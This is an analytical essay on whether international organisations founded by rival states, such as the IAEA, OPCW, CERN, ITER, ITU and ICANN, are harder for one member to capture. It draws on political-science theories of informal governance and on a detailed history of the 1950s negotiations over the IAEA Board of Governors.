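# Are international bodies founded by rival powers harder for one member to capture?

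## Six international bodies and the rivalries behind them

States set up international organisations to do jobs that none of them can do alone, or that none would trust another to do for everyone. Some of the best-known ones in science and technology came out of talks between states hostile to each other. American and Soviet diplomats worked on the charter of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1956, while both countries were building nuclear arsenals for use against each other. Negotiators in that position have an obvious motive to write rules that stop the other side from taking over, but those rules may not hold once the organisation is running and members can pressure its staff, withhold money or leave.

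Capture here means that one member can repeatedly turn a body's decisions to its own ends, against the body's mandate and the wishes of most other members. If founders who distrust each other write protective rules, the bodies they found should be harder to capture than those founded by friends or by a single government. Six organisations allow a rough check: the IAEA, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the physics laboratory CERN, the fusion project ITER, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), and ICANN, which coordinates the internet's addresses.

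People now ask the question with artificial intelligence in mind. Proposals for an international AI body range from an inspectorate to a joint laboratory. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), for example, is part of a series on whether governments should develop artificial general intelligence together. Such a body would achieve little without the United States and China, whose companies build most of the leading systems, and each government would have reason to fear that the other would end up controlling it. China might see any body with its offices, computers and senior staff in the United States or allied countries as an American instrument. The United States might worry more about votes, since China could try to build a majority with the other members.

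In the 1950s, Moscow similarly worried that the United States would dominate the peaceful uses of atomic energy worldwide, according to *The Soviet Union and the Creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency*. Moscow joined the talks anyway because it expected membership to bring political influence and scientific contacts.

### How an international body is built

Most international bodies have the same four parts. A charter, usually a treaty, creates the body and sets out its mandate (what it may do), who can join and how members vote. An assembly brings all the members together. A governing board, sometimes called a council, is a smaller committee of member states that runs the body between assembly meetings. The secretariat is the permanent staff, led by a director-general or secretary-general.

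The Statute of the IAEA is a typical charter. All members meet once a year in a General Conference, where each has one vote. A Board of Governors, now with 35 seats, carries out the agency's functions. The Board appoints the Director General for four years, with the Conference's approval, and controls the Director General's work. Staff may not seek or take instructions from any government, and governments promise not to try to influence them. A simple majority of those present and voting settles most questions in both the Conference and the Board. A two-thirds majority is needed in both bodies for the budget, and in the Conference to amend the Statute or suspend a member.

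Organisations divide power among these parts differently, so the part a state would try to capture varies. In the IAEA it would be the Board. David Fischer, who helped to negotiate the Statute and then worked for the agency until 1981, describes an unusual concentration of power there in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1997). The Board draws up the rules for safeguards (the accounting and inspections that check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons) and judges whether a state has broken them. The Conference can send a budget back to the Board but cannot change it, and in the agency's first forty years it never sent one back. In most of the United Nations' specialised agencies, by contrast, the conference of all members makes the final decisions and can rewrite the budget.

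Every part of the OPCW had a role in its latest budget. The Director-General drafted it, the Executive Council (the OPCW's 41-seat governing board) considered it and passed it on, and the Conference of the States Parties adopted it on 25 November 2025 (OPCW, 2025).

Smaller organisations can do without a separate board. CERN and ITER each have a single council on which every member sits. The ITU's full conference meets only once every four years, so much of the work falls to its 48-seat Council and its staff. ICANN, unlike the others, is a private non-profit corporation with a board of directors, and governments have only an advisory committee.

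Voting rules vary as well. Under majority voting each member usually has one vote and the larger side wins, sometimes with a higher bar such as two-thirds. Unanimity lets any single member block a decision. Weighted voting gives some members more votes than others, often because they pay more. Forethought's note gives a count of 266 organisations from the decades after the Second World War, in which about 45% used majority voting, 35% unanimity and 20% weighted voting. It also reports a finding by the political scientists Blake and Payton that small organisations and those dealing with security lean towards unanimity. (The note describes itself as rough, and much of it comes from conversations with language models, so the percentages are best taken as approximate.)

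That leaning makes sense if states in security bodies fear each other most. Unanimity protects a member from decisions the rest would impose on it, but it makes every decision slow and some impossible. A rule that guards against capture can therefore cause deadlock, in which members block each other from making decisions the body's mandate calls for.

### What each body does and who founded it

The IAEA, based in Vienna, promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and checks that nuclear material does not go into weapons. Checking is the bigger job, and in *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025), the IAEA proposed spending €171.4 million of its €436.1 million operating budget for 2026 on verification. The agency had 181 member states in December 2025 and employs about 2,500 people, according to ABC 17 News.

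President Eisenhower proposed the agency at the United Nations in December 1953. Moscow dismissed the idea, and in May 1954 Washington replied that it would go ahead with or without the Soviet Union. The Soviet government agreed to take part in July 1955, after the United States and seven friendly states had already drafted much of the charter. The Statute came into force in 1957. Meanwhile, by Fischer's figures, the American arsenal grew from 1,200 warheads in 1952 to 18,700 in 1960, and the Soviet one from 50 to 1,700.

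The OPCW, based in The Hague, carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Its inspectors verify that states destroy the weapons they declare, and visit civilian chemical plants to check that nobody is making new ones. The 2026 budget funds 210 of these plant inspections.

The Chemical Weapons Convention took decades to negotiate. According to a chronology by the Federation of American Scientists, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to bilateral talks in 1974. In 1984 Vice President Bush presented an American draft with on-site inspection. The Soviet Union immediately dismissed it, but it became the basis of the negotiation. In 1987 the Soviet foreign minister accepted short-notice inspections that a state could not refuse. The two countries then tried out data exchanges under a September 1989 memorandum,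 which the PIR Center, a Russian research institute, counts among the agreements that led to the treaty. In June 1990 they agreed to destroy most of their chemical weapons.

The Soviet Union no longer existed by the time 130 countries signed the convention in January 1993, and Russia was not yet a member when the treaty took effect on 29 April 1997. RFE/RL reported in *Russia* (1997) that the Russian parliament had postponed ratification a few days earlier, citing the cost of destroying some 40,000 tons of chemical weapons. The parliament also asked other states not to exclude Russia from the bodies that would oversee the treaty. It ratified the treaty later that year.

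ITER is building an experimental reactor in southern France to test whether nuclear fusion can be a source of energy. The project goes back to the Geneva summit of November 1985, where Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev called for international work on fusion. The United States, the Soviet Union, Japan and the European Community began joint design work in 1988. China, South Korea and India joined later, and the present organisation dates from 2007. Its members contribute mostly by supplying parts that their own industries make.

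CERN runs particle accelerators under the French-Swiss border near Geneva. Twelve European states founded it in 1954, nine years after the Second World War. West Germany and Italy joined France, Greece, Norway, the Netherlands and others that German or Italian troops had occupied during the war. No member of the Soviet bloc took part. Yugoslavia, one of the twelve, was communist but had broken with Moscow in 1948. The founders limited the laboratory to research with no military purpose and required it to publish its results, so they had much less to dispute than the negotiators in the nuclear and chemical talks.

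The ITU is the oldest of the six. It divides radio frequencies among uses, keeps satellites from interfering with each other and sets technical standards for telecommunications. Twenty European states created it in Paris in 1865 as the International Telegraph Union, so that telegrams could cross borders under common rules and tariffs. The founders were competitors, and two of them, Prussia and Austria, went to war with each other the following year. The United States and the Soviet Union joined in the following century, and both remained members through the Cold War.

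ICANN, in Los Angeles, coordinates the internet's domain names and numerical addresses so that a name leads to the same place everywhere. It began in 1998 as a Californian corporation, after the United States government decided to privatize the job, and it worked under contract to that government until 2016. Other governments commented on the plans but had no veto over them. Because ICANN had no rival founders, it is a useful comparison with the IAEA. If it has resisted capture as well as the IAEA has, mutual suspicion among the IAEA's founders probably was not what protected the IAEA.

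### Grading the rivalries

Strictly defined, founding rivals are states that were adversaries when they negotiated a body's charter and that wrote its rules partly to guard against each other. Only the IAEA fully meets this definition. The OPCW and ITER come close, because American and Soviet leaders started both efforts as adversaries. But relations had improved well before diplomats finished the chemical weapons treaty. ITER's seven members signed their agreement in 2006, 21 years after the Geneva summit, and by then they were bargaining mostly over cost, contracts and the site.

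CERN and the ITU rank in the middle for rivalry among their founders, and ICANN ranks lowest. CERN's founders had been enemies within living memory, but by then all except Yugoslavia and neutral Sweden and Switzerland belonged to the same camp. The ITU's founders were active competitors, but they wanted something modest from each other, and the sharper rivalry of the Cold War began long after the union's basic practices were established.

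Judging rival-founded bodies only by the ones that exist leaves out the cases where rivals tried and failed. The United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946 to bring nuclear weapons under control. The American proposal, the Baruch Plan, would have kept the Soviet veto out of enforcement, and by 1948 the commission had concluded that its work was no longer meaningful. Joining the IAEA committed states to far less. As Fischer points out, a new member's only legal duty was to pay its share of the costs, and it had to accept safeguards only if it received the agency's help. The University of Vienna's *The Creation of the IAEA* quotes Bernhard Bechhoefer, an American diplomat in the talks, as saying that "the most significant feature of the negotiations was that they succeeded". They may have succeeded partly because the early agency posed little threat to anyone. A body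 that escapes capture for years may have good rules, or it may have too little power to be worth capturing.

The six bodies also do very different work, which makes them hard to compare. A government has more to gain from skewing a weapons inspection than from skewing a physics experiment, whoever founded the organisation. Six cases are too few to separate the effect of rivalry from the effect of the work statistically. It is more useful to take one rule at a time, such as who picks the director, and examine what happened when a powerful member challenged it.

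The table compares the six bodies. The IAEA and OPCW budgets are for 2026, and the other sums are approximate.

| Body | Founded | Founders | Rivalry | Members | Main voting rule | Budget | Seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | 1957 | More than 50 states, including the US and the Soviet Union | High | 181 | One vote each; simple majority, two-thirds for the budget | €442.1 million (proposed regular budget) | Vienna |
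| OPCW | 1997 | 87 states, including the US and China; Russia later that year | High, but easing before signature | 193 | Consensus if possible; otherwise two-thirds on matters of substance | €82.9 million | The Hague |
| ITER | 2007, from a 1985 summit | China, EU, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea, US | High at the start, lower by signature | 7 | Weighted by contribution; unanimity for the largest decisions | Over €20 billion in total to build | Saint-Paul-lez-Durance, France |
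| CERN | 1954 | 12 European states | Medium: recent wartime enemies | 25 (2025) | One vote each; simple majority for most decisions | Over CHF 1 billion a year | Geneva |
| ITU | 1865 | 20 European states | Medium: competitors, later both Cold War camps | 194 | One vote each; simple majority, with consensus preferred | About CHF 160 million a year | Geneva |
| ICANN | 1998 | A private corporation, on a US government initiative | None | No member states | Majority of its board of directors | About $145 million a year | Los Angeles |

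The pairing that matters for an AI body is the United States and China, but they were founding members together in only two of these bodies, the OPCW and ITER, and in both cases a long American-Soviet phase came first. The IAEA's *List of Member States* lists China as joining in 1984, 27 years after the Americans and Soviets, so China did not help write the original Statute.

The high-rivalry bodies don't share a voting rule. American and Soviet negotiators accepted simple majorities for most business at the IAEA, the chemical weapons treaty requires two-thirds, and ITER's members kept a veto over the budget and the choice of director. The bodies' locations are more consistent. They have their headquarters in Austria, the Netherlands and France, and none is in the United States, Russia or China. Of the six bodies, only ICANN is based in one of those three powers, the United States.

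## Telling capture from influence and deadlock

Powerful states get their way in international bodies more often than weak ones do, and that alone is not capture. A large member may send better-prepared delegates, win the argument, or hold more votes under rules that everyone accepted. All of that is influence, and it is ordinary politics. Four questions help to tell it apart from capture when a decision seems to favour a powerful member:

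1. Did the decision depart from the body's mandate?
2. Did it serve the particular interests of one member?
3. Would most of the other members have chosen something else?
4. Does this keep happening?

A body is captured only if the answer to all four questions is yes. If a group of allies acts together in place of the single member, it is bloc capture. A single episode, such as the removal of José Bustani as head of the OPCW in 2002, can expose a weakness but is not enough to establish capture.

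The other members' wishes are usually the hardest thing to find out, because many bodies avoid voting. In *The Limits of Expertise in International Organizations*, Malis, Rosendorff and Smith describe how the chairs of the World Bank and International Monetary Fund (IMF) boards keep an informal tally of the votes behind each speaker and declare a consensus once the required majority is reached. A recorded consensus can therefore hide considerable opposition, and minutes or later testimony may be better evidence than the decision itself.

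The frequency of exceptions is easier to judge. Members sometimes have good reason to change a body's course, such as when its old policies no longer serve its goals under new conditions. Lall (2023), in *Making International Institutions Work*, points out that such changes are infrequent and usually involve many states acting together, since agreement in a large group takes effort. Frequent exceptions that all suit the same government are more suspicious.

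The Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), which governments set up in 1945 to end hunger, is a good test case for these questions. Lall, in *Beyond Institutional Design* (2017), recounts how the big Western food producers, above all the United States, dominated it for three decades. In 1954 they got its council to endorse guidelines under which food aid must not displace a poor country's commercial imports. They also blocked staff proposals for a world food reserve because they feared it would lower farm prices. These decisions fit poorly with the FAO's mandate, served the big producers and formed a pattern. It is less clear what most members wanted in 1954, since the council endorsed the guidelines. By the 1960s and 1970s, though, newly independent members were demanding more food aid and not getting it, which looks like bloc capture.

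From 1980, the FAO's rich members reduced, delayed or withheld their contributions and occasionally threatened to leave. The organisation has been short of money and deadlocked for much of the time since. The usual signs of deadlock are decisions that the mandate requires but nobody makes, senior posts that stay empty, and agenda items that are postponed from one meeting to the next.

Deadlock protects members less well than it appears to. No member can steer a body that decides nothing, but a state that wants nothing to happen, perhaps because it is under investigation, gets what it wants from delay. This is deadlock rather than capture because the state has stopped the body without being able to direct it, though the harm to other members can be just as great.

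### How powerful states get round the rules

In *Controlling Institutions* (2011), the political scientist Randall Stone sets out the best-known theory of how strong states control international bodies. He argues that every such body runs on two sets of rules. The formal rules, about votes and procedures, mainly protect weak states. The informal rules, which Stone calls informal governance, let powerful states exercise control outside the formal ones when the stakes are high.

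The argument is that a powerful state needs the other members to take part willingly, because their participation gives the body legitimacy. The body would lose that legitimacy if it plainly took orders from one government. So in ordinary times the powerful state lets the formal rules operate and accepts some decisions it dislikes.

Occasionally a powerful state cares intensely about an issue. What happens then depends on its outside option, meaning what it can do alone or with allies if it leaves or ignores the body. In Stone's account, a state with a good outside option cannot credibly promise to obey a rule that hurts it badly. For example, when the United Nations Security Council did not support American policy in the former Yugoslavia and Iraq, Washington sidelined it. Weaker members know this could happen, and many would rather have a body that sometimes makes exceptions for its strongest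 member than one that member ignores, so they tolerate the exceptions and informal access to the staff. Each exception reduces the body's legitimacy somewhat, which gives the powerful state a reason to limit them.

Stone's main example is the IMF, which lends to governments in financial crisis. Its members have votes roughly in proportion to the money they put in, and the United States has about 17%. The largest decisions, such as amending the charter or admitting a member, need 85% of the votes, so the United States can block them alone. But an ordinary loan needs only half the votes, so on paper the United States can neither push one through nor stop one by itself.

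Stone instead attributes the control to a weak executive board and a strong management, which give Washington a back channel to the people who negotiate the loans. In an earlier version of the argument, which Malis and colleagues summarise, the staff keep the American representatives well informed but deliberately don't tell other governments how far the IMF would give way to a borrower, in case someone leaks it.

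If this is right, American influence should appear mostly as exceptions to the rules for countries that matter to Washington and urgently need money. Stone tested these predictions on the IMF's records of loan conditions imposed, changed or waived, and studied five crises in detail: Mexico in 1994–95, Indonesia and South Korea in 1997, Russia in 1998 and Argentina in 2001. Several studies, including Stone's, have found that countries politically important to the United States get IMF loans with fewer and softer conditions. Loan conditions can also be used as a threat. In 1992 Zimbabwe reversed its position in the Security Council after hearing that a vote against an American-backed resolution on Iraq could bring new conditions on its IMF loans.

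Malis and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Mark Copelovitch and Ryan Powers that challenges the usual view of American influence over the IMF. They also report that the United States regularly loses votes in the development banks. According to a State Department report of April 1978, governments had voted on more than 500 loans at the international lenders since January 1977. The United States opposed 10 and abstained on 17, but the lenders approved all 27.

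Those defeats fit Stone's theory if the loans mattered little to Washington. But the theory is testable only if one judges the stakes before looking at the outcome. Otherwise, anyone can explain every American win by saying the stakes were high and every loss by saying they were low. Stone judged the stakes by the borrower's importance and the urgency of its need. The same rule applies to the nuclear and chemical weapons bodies. On the evidence so far, the IMF comes close to capture in crisis loans to countries that Washington cares about, but probably not in the rest of its work.

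### Why staff lean towards the strongest member

Stone's back channel involves someone exerting pressure, but Malis and colleagues show that a secretariat may favour the strongest member even if nobody does. They model a development bank with a staff, one dominant state (the hegemon) and many other members. The staff care only about getting projects approved. They propose a project and report honestly on its quality, and the members then decide whether to approve it.

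The staff put effort *c* into preparing a proposal. Approval brings them a benefit ψ, and rejection damages their reputation by ρ. If *p* is the chance of approval, the expected gain from proposing is *p*(ψ − *c*) − (1 − *p*)(*c* + ρ). That is positive only when *p* is above (*c* + ρ)/(ψ + ρ), so the staff hold back any proposal whose chance of approval looks lower than that.

The chance of approval depends on the hegemon's share of the votes, α, which is below one half in the model. A project needs half of all votes. If the hegemon is in favour, the project needs (1 − 2α)/(2 − 2α) of the remaining votes. If the hegemon is against, it needs 1/(2 − 2α). With the American share of 17%, these thresholds are about 40% and 60%. With 30%, the share the United States took when the IMF opened in 1947, they would be about 29% and 71%.

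A mediocre project can therefore pass if the hegemon likes it, while one it dislikes has to be very good. The staff know this and set their standards accordingly, which Malis and colleagues call "shading" the recommendations. The staff can do this without instructions from the hegemon or sympathy for its politics.

The other members can see the shading but accept it because they can use the hegemon's money and the staff's knowledge. They may even do better by giving the hegemon a sizable share of the votes, since staff who fear rejection propose too little. But as the hegemon's share of the votes approaches one half, its projects pass almost regardless of quality, and the others are better off outside. In the 1940s Harry Dexter White, the chief American negotiator of the IMF, thought that if one or two countries controlled the fund, it was "very doubtful if many countries would be willing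 to participate". The United States supplied about 60% of the money but took only about 30% of the votes.

Better expertise reduces the shading. Each member combines its own rough idea of a project's quality with the staff's report, and gives the report more weight the more accurate it is. If the staff are very good, nearly all members follow the report, so good projects win easily, bad ones fail, and it hardly matters whether the hurdle is 40% or 60%.

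But a hegemon may not want to belong to such an expert body. Suppose a fraction τ of projects help the hegemon's friends and the rest help its enemies. On average, a project is worth η to the hegemon if it helps a friend and −η if it helps an enemy. With perfectly informed staff, the hegemon's average return on an approved project is η(2τ − 1), minus its share of the project's cost. If half the projects or fewer go to friends, the return is negative and the hegemon stays out. Malis and colleagues expect this "in a bipolar world", where two great powers divide most countries between them. The result assumes that the hegemon cares only about politics, so rivals who both valued the body's work might still join.

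The model has one hegemon, but the arithmetic extends to two. Suppose two rivals each hold 17% of the votes and take opposite sides. Their votes cancel out, so a proposal needs half of the remaining votes whichever rival supports it, and the staff gain nothing by pleasing either. If the rivals agree, they need only 24% of the remaining votes. On this reasoning, staff are safer when the great powers disagree than when they agree.

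Equal voting does something similar. On the IAEA's 35-seat Board, when everyone votes, a proposal that the United States supports needs 17 of the other 34 votes, and one that it opposes needs 18. Any serious American hold over the IAEA would therefore have to come from something other than its own vote, such as money, jobs, allies or a threat to leave. The model leaves out all of these, as well as vote trading between members. The evidence offered for it is the history of the IMF and the World Bank, where the American voting share fell as the staff became more expert and other members richer. That history fits the model, but it would also fit other explanations.

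### Other reasons a body might stay independent

An independent body with rival founders may owe its independence to something other than its founders' rivalry, most obviously the current balance of power among its members. Stone observes that where no single member dominates, as in the European Union, a handful of major members negotiate and share informal control. Malis and colleagues describe a 2010 study by Copelovitch that found something similar in the IMF. When the five largest shareholders agreed, they got what they wanted, and when they disagreed, the staff had more freedom to act. A body founded by friendly states would get the same protection if its leading members later fell out.

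Low stakes could also explain it, since governments may have had little to gain from controlling CERN or the early IAEA.

A third possibility is that the staff protect themselves. Ranjit Lall holds this view and has tested it on more organisations than anyone else discussed here. He starts from what he calls the Jekyll and Hyde problem. Before a body exists, states think about what they could gain together. Once it is running, circumstances change in ways nobody foresaw, and members are tempted to use it for narrow national ends. Rules written at the founding don't stop them, because there is no authority above states to enforce those rules. If Lall is right, founders who distrust each other will get little protection from any safeguards they write.

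Lall's first study compared 53 organisations on two measures of independence. The first was based on their written rules, including whether staff could propose policies, draft the budget and set the agenda, whether governing bodies decided by majority, and whether money could come from sources other than states. The second covered independence in practice, for which he surveyed the heads of all 53 and checked the accounts. The correlation between the two measures was only 0.35 and not statistically significant. He compared both with performance ratings by the British, Australian, Danish, Dutch and Swedish governments. Organisations that were independent in practice did significantly better in five of six analyses, while independence on paper made no significant difference in any. The results held when he allowed for how unequal the members were in power and how similarly they voted at the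 United Nations.

His later book covers 54 institutions, with 293 yearly observations between 2008 and 2018, and adds ratings from a network of donor countries. A one-standard-deviation increase in actual independence was associated with a rise from the middle of the performance ranking to the 74th percentile. The same increase in formal independence was associated with a rise to only the 52nd percentile.

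In Lall's account, actual independence comes mainly from partners, such as charities, companies and other international bodies, that share the work and will lobby governments not to interfere with the staff. It also comes mainly from doing work that governments find hard to supervise, such as designing programmes or running field operations. Institutions with stronger partnerships ranked well above the middle for independence, and those that did this kind of work ranked higher still.

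The charters of the FAO and the World Food Programme, which delivers food aid, both give staff wide powers. At the FAO, committees of government delegates took over the job of proposing policy, but World Food Programme staff kept it. During the Cold War, they pushed through projects in Cuba, Ethiopia, Nicaragua and Vietnam over informal American opposition.

These findings are less encouraging for an inspectorate. The main job of the IAEA and the OPCW is to monitor whether states comply with rules, which Lall classes among the tasks that governments can supervise with little effort. Institutions that monitor compliance were less independent on average, although the difference was no longer statistically significant once he controlled for other factors.

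Lall's data also include a rough test of rivalry. He used members' votes in the UN General Assembly to measure how far apart their foreign policies were, and found no clear link with independence. This doesn't settle much, because most of his institutions have nearly worldwide membership and so score almost the same. The middle half of the observations fall between 0.71 and 0.76, while the full range runs from 0.03 to 1.01. The measure also covers current disagreement among all members, so it doesn't show whether the leading ones were enemies when the institution was founded.

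Lall measured performance and independence, and a body can perform badly even if no one has captured it. Donor governments also chose which institutions to rate, mostly ones they fund, so aid and health agencies dominate the sample. It is uncertain how well the results apply to weapons inspectors, but they are good evidence against trusting a charter without looking at what happened under it.

### The Baruch Plan and the bodies that never existed

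All of this evidence comes from bodies that states managed to create, so it leaves out failures such as the Baruch Plan of 1946. Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the twelve-member UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June, and Andrei Gromyko replied with a Soviet proposal five days later. In October the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, publicly condemned the plan as a device to preserve the American monopoly on the bomb.

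The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* draws on Stalin's papers to trace the Soviet side of the talks. Moscow wanted a ban on atomic weapons but at first offered little on how to verify it. One of its scientific advisers warned that this made the Soviet position look weak. In November Stalin agreed to propose permanent inspection bodies, but within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

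At the end of the year the commission endorsed a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. That majority would have carried almost any ordinary decision, but the plan could not get past the Soviet veto in the Security Council. Better voting rules probably wouldn't have saved it either. In August 1945 Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would never have given it up and knew Truman would not give up the American weapons.

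Failures like this one create a selection problem. Rivals tend to agree when the proposed body is too weak to hurt them, as the early IAEA was, or when their interests happen to coincide, which gives members less reason to attempt capture. Suppose that rivals discuss ten bodies and can agree only on the three least powerful. If all three stayed independent for decades, someone who counted only those three would credit the founders' careful rules, even though the rules might have had no effect.

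The model by Malis and colleagues suggests a further bias. If great powers refuse to join bodies whose staff are too expert to favour them, the bodies they do join may be the ones where some favouritism remains.

Following a single body as its powers grow avoids part of the problem. If the founders' rules kept working after the body became worth capturing, that would be much better evidence than an uneventful first decade.

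### What would count as evidence

Each explanation implies something different about what happened to the six bodies.

| Why a body stayed independent | What should have happened if this is right |
|---|---|
| Its founders were rivals | Rules written out of mutual fear stopped a member that had the means and motive to take over; similar pressure succeeded in bodies without rival founders |
| It has several strong members now | Independence rose and fell with the balance of power while the charter stayed the same |
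| The stakes were low | Nobody tried hard to control it until its work became important, and then someone succeeded |
| Its staff have expertise and allies | Bodies with similar charters fared differently, depending on their staff and partners |

The end of the Cold War helps to separate the effect of the founders' rules from the effect of Soviet power. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, but the IAEA kept its Statute. If the rules protected the agency, American control should not have increased much afterwards. A clear increase would mean that Soviet power had been protecting it.

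A protective rule alone is weak evidence that rivalry makes a body harder to capture. Harry Dexter White limited the American vote at the IMF to attract smaller countries, and the fund's main designers, the United States and Britain, were wartime allies. Crediting rivalry requires evidence from the negotiating record that the founders wanted the rule because they feared each other, and evidence that the rule made a difference when a powerful member later pushed against it.

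## Dividing the seats and votes

The governing board was the hardest part of the IAEA's charter to negotiate. It would run the agency and decide most questions by simple majority, so a government with reliable supporters in more than half the seats could expect to win almost every vote. Diplomatic papers from 1954 to 1956 show that the Americans counted their supporters and the Soviets tried to reserve seats for their own.

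### Bargaining over the IAEA's board

According to the State Department's *History of IAEA Negotiations* (1956), the Soviet government asked early on, in a note of September 1954, that no state or group of states have a privileged position that would let it force its will on others. The Soviets also wanted questions about members' security to go to the UN Security Council, where they had a veto.

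The draft charter that Washington circulated in August 1955 gave most of the power to countries with nuclear technology and materials. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026), a history of the board based on the agency's archives, describes a plan for 16 seats. Five would go to the most important contributors of nuclear material and technical help, five to other leading producers and contributors, and six to states elected by the whole membership. Burma feared a "monopoly" by some countries. Israel complained that no major international organisation chose its governing body by "so tortuous a method".

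The Soviet Union proposed a much weaker agency. Wadsworth's report to the Secretary of State, *Report of the Chairman United States Delegation to the Working Level Meeting* (1956), lists the Soviet demands. The UN General Assembly and Security Council would control the agency, and the conference of all members would have final authority inside it. Its budget would have a ceiling, and no country could contribute more than 15%. Changes to the charter would need a three-quarters majority. Most of these rules would have made it harder for the United States to run the agency, but they would also have left the agency with little to do.

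Twelve delegations met in Washington from 27 February to 18 April 1956 to work out a common text. Eight came from the United States and the seven friendly governments that had helped with its draft: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, France, Portugal and South Africa. The others were Brazil, Czechoslovakia, India and the Soviet Union. Most of the charter passed unanimously. A few important provisions passed by nine votes to three, with the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia and India in the minority, and a Soviet proposal to put Communist China on the board lost by the same margin.

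The delegations divided differently over the make-up of the board. The United States wanted a majority of technically qualified members, while India and the Soviet Union wanted geography to count for more. India's delegate warned that if a few industrial powers dominated the board, the result would be "a colonial situation as bad or worse than any" before it. Five countries that produced uranium or other raw nuclear materials insisted on their own seats.

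The meeting broke off for four weeks of private talks, after which India proposed a formula that combined nuclear capability with region. The United States and eight others accepted it on condition that the board gain two more seats. The United States expected one to go to a Western European country, as a supplier of technical assistance, and the other to a Latin American country, by election. India thought these additions upset the regional balance and abstained on the final formula. The Soviet Union tried, without much persistence, to get a guaranteed fourth seat for Eastern Europe, then voted for the formula.

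The resulting board had 23 members. The table shows the categories in the *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1957) and the countries that first filled them.

| Seats | Who fills them | First holders, 1957 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 for the states most advanced in nuclear technology | Outgoing board | Canada, France, Soviet Union, UK, US |
| 5 for the most advanced state in each region that those five leave out | Outgoing board | Australia, Brazil, India, Japan, South Africa |
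| 2 for producers of raw nuclear materials, chosen from Belgium, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Portugal | Outgoing board | Czechoslovakia, Portugal |
| 1 for a supplier of technical assistance | Outgoing board | Sweden |
| 10 elected, with at least one from every region except North America | Conference of all members | Argentina, Egypt, Guatemala, Indonesia, Italy, Pakistan, Peru, Romania, South Korea, Turkey |

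Each outgoing board chose 13 of the next board's 23 members, so a majority could largely reproduce itself. A preparatory commission chose the first 13. The criteria left little doubt about who would get the top places, and neither superpower had to win an election to keep its seat.

Wadsworth told Washington that the majority would be "pro-Western for all important political and technical decisions" for the foreseeable future. He counted at least 13 members that would work with the United States, though his list has 14. If every member voted, an ordinary decision needed 12 votes and the budget needed 16. The United States could expect to win ordinary decisions with one or two votes to spare, but it needed two or three more members to pass the budget.

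The Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia and Romania held the Soviet bloc's three seats on the first board. Blocking a budget took eight votes and blocking anything else took twelve, so the Soviet Union could not block a decision without help from countries such as India, Egypt and Indonesia. It had voted for the rule that gave it a permanent seat without a veto.

### Why both superpowers defended the formula

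Wadsworth explained the Soviet vote by saying that membership required little of Moscow beyond its dues, and that opposing an agency in which most other countries had high hopes would have looked bad. Any board decisions the Soviet Union disliked would mostly affect other countries.

The text then went to a conference of 86 states in New York, held from 20 September to 26 October 1956. Several of them tried to reopen the question of seats. The Philippines proposed making the three places for producers and suppliers elected, but did not press for a vote. Liberia wanted separate regions for Africa and the Middle East. Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Syria asked for two guaranteed elected seats for the combined region, and Mexico replied that Latin America would ask for more too if that request was granted. The Liberian and four-country amendments both failed. According to South Africa's later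 account, the vote on the four-country amendment was tied.

The United States and the Soviet Union both opposed any change to the board. *Observations on the IAEA Conference*, an internal American memorandum by Gerard Smith (1956), gives their reasons. Washington thought changing the formula would cause delay and might wreck the conference. Moscow wanted to keep the special position the formula gave to Poland and Czechoslovakia, two of the four countries eligible for the producers' seats. Smith saw "little or no mutuality of interest" in this shared opposition and wrote that the two governments were cooperating to advance opposing political interests.

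The voting procedure in New York also helped the twelve governments that had written the Washington text. Any change to the text needed a two-thirds majority, which Smith put at more than 55 votes. If all twelve opposed a change, at least three-quarters of the other 74 governments had to support it for it to pass. The conference voted on some sixty amendments and adopted about half, all with American support.

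The Soviet delegation acted as though the two powers could manage the conference between themselves. It offered to drop most of its amendments if the Americans would back another Eastern European seat on the preparatory commission. The Americans showed no interest, but the Soviets held back their amendments anyway, then accused the Americans of breaking a deal.

The negotiating record supports part of the argument about founding rivals. Moscow asked for rules against domination by one state or group, and the Americans planned their majority with the Soviet Union in mind. But under the agreed formula, the Soviet side could still lose nearly every vote. It was safe from the agency in 1957 because the agency could require so little of it. This fits the explanation that the stakes were low better than the one that the founders wrote careful rules.

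### How the board grew, and why it stopped

Trouble over the seats began at the first election, in 1957. Three of the ten elected seats were not assigned to any region, and some of the Washington negotiators believed they had an unwritten agreement that one would go to Africa and the Middle East and two to Latin America. Morocco stood and lost, and the seats went to Guatemala, Peru and Turkey. South Africa's delegate later said that this had created a climate of mistrust. Because the agreement was unwritten, members who had not been party to it saw no reason to follow it.

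In 1961 the conference approved an amendment that added two elected seats and guaranteed three seats to Africa and the Middle East. At the same session, it again failed to elect an African candidate, which India's delegate called "somewhat amazing, to put it mildly". As a stopgap, Britain proposed inviting two African states to sit with the board without a vote, and Ghana and Tunisia accepted. The amendment came into force in February 1963 and brought the board to 25 seats.

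In the same debate, the Soviet Union attacked the whole formula. It complained of an "automatic voting majority" of the Western powers and their allies, and argued for a board divided equally among socialist, capitalist and neutral members, which would have given each group eight of 24 seats. No camp could have passed anything alone, and the neutral states would usually have decided the outcome. The Soviet Union never made a formal proposal, and the idea went no further.

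A bigger test came after 1968, when states began to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty required every member without nuclear weapons to accept the agency's safeguards, so a seat on the board now mattered much more. The review of the board had produced eight competing plans by February 1970. Most governments eventually backed a Western-supported text that raised the number of "most advanced" seats from five to nine and abolished the special seats for producers. The Soviet Union backed a smaller board and warned against disturbing the political balance of 1956. Czechoslovakia objected that Western Europe would get too many permanent places.

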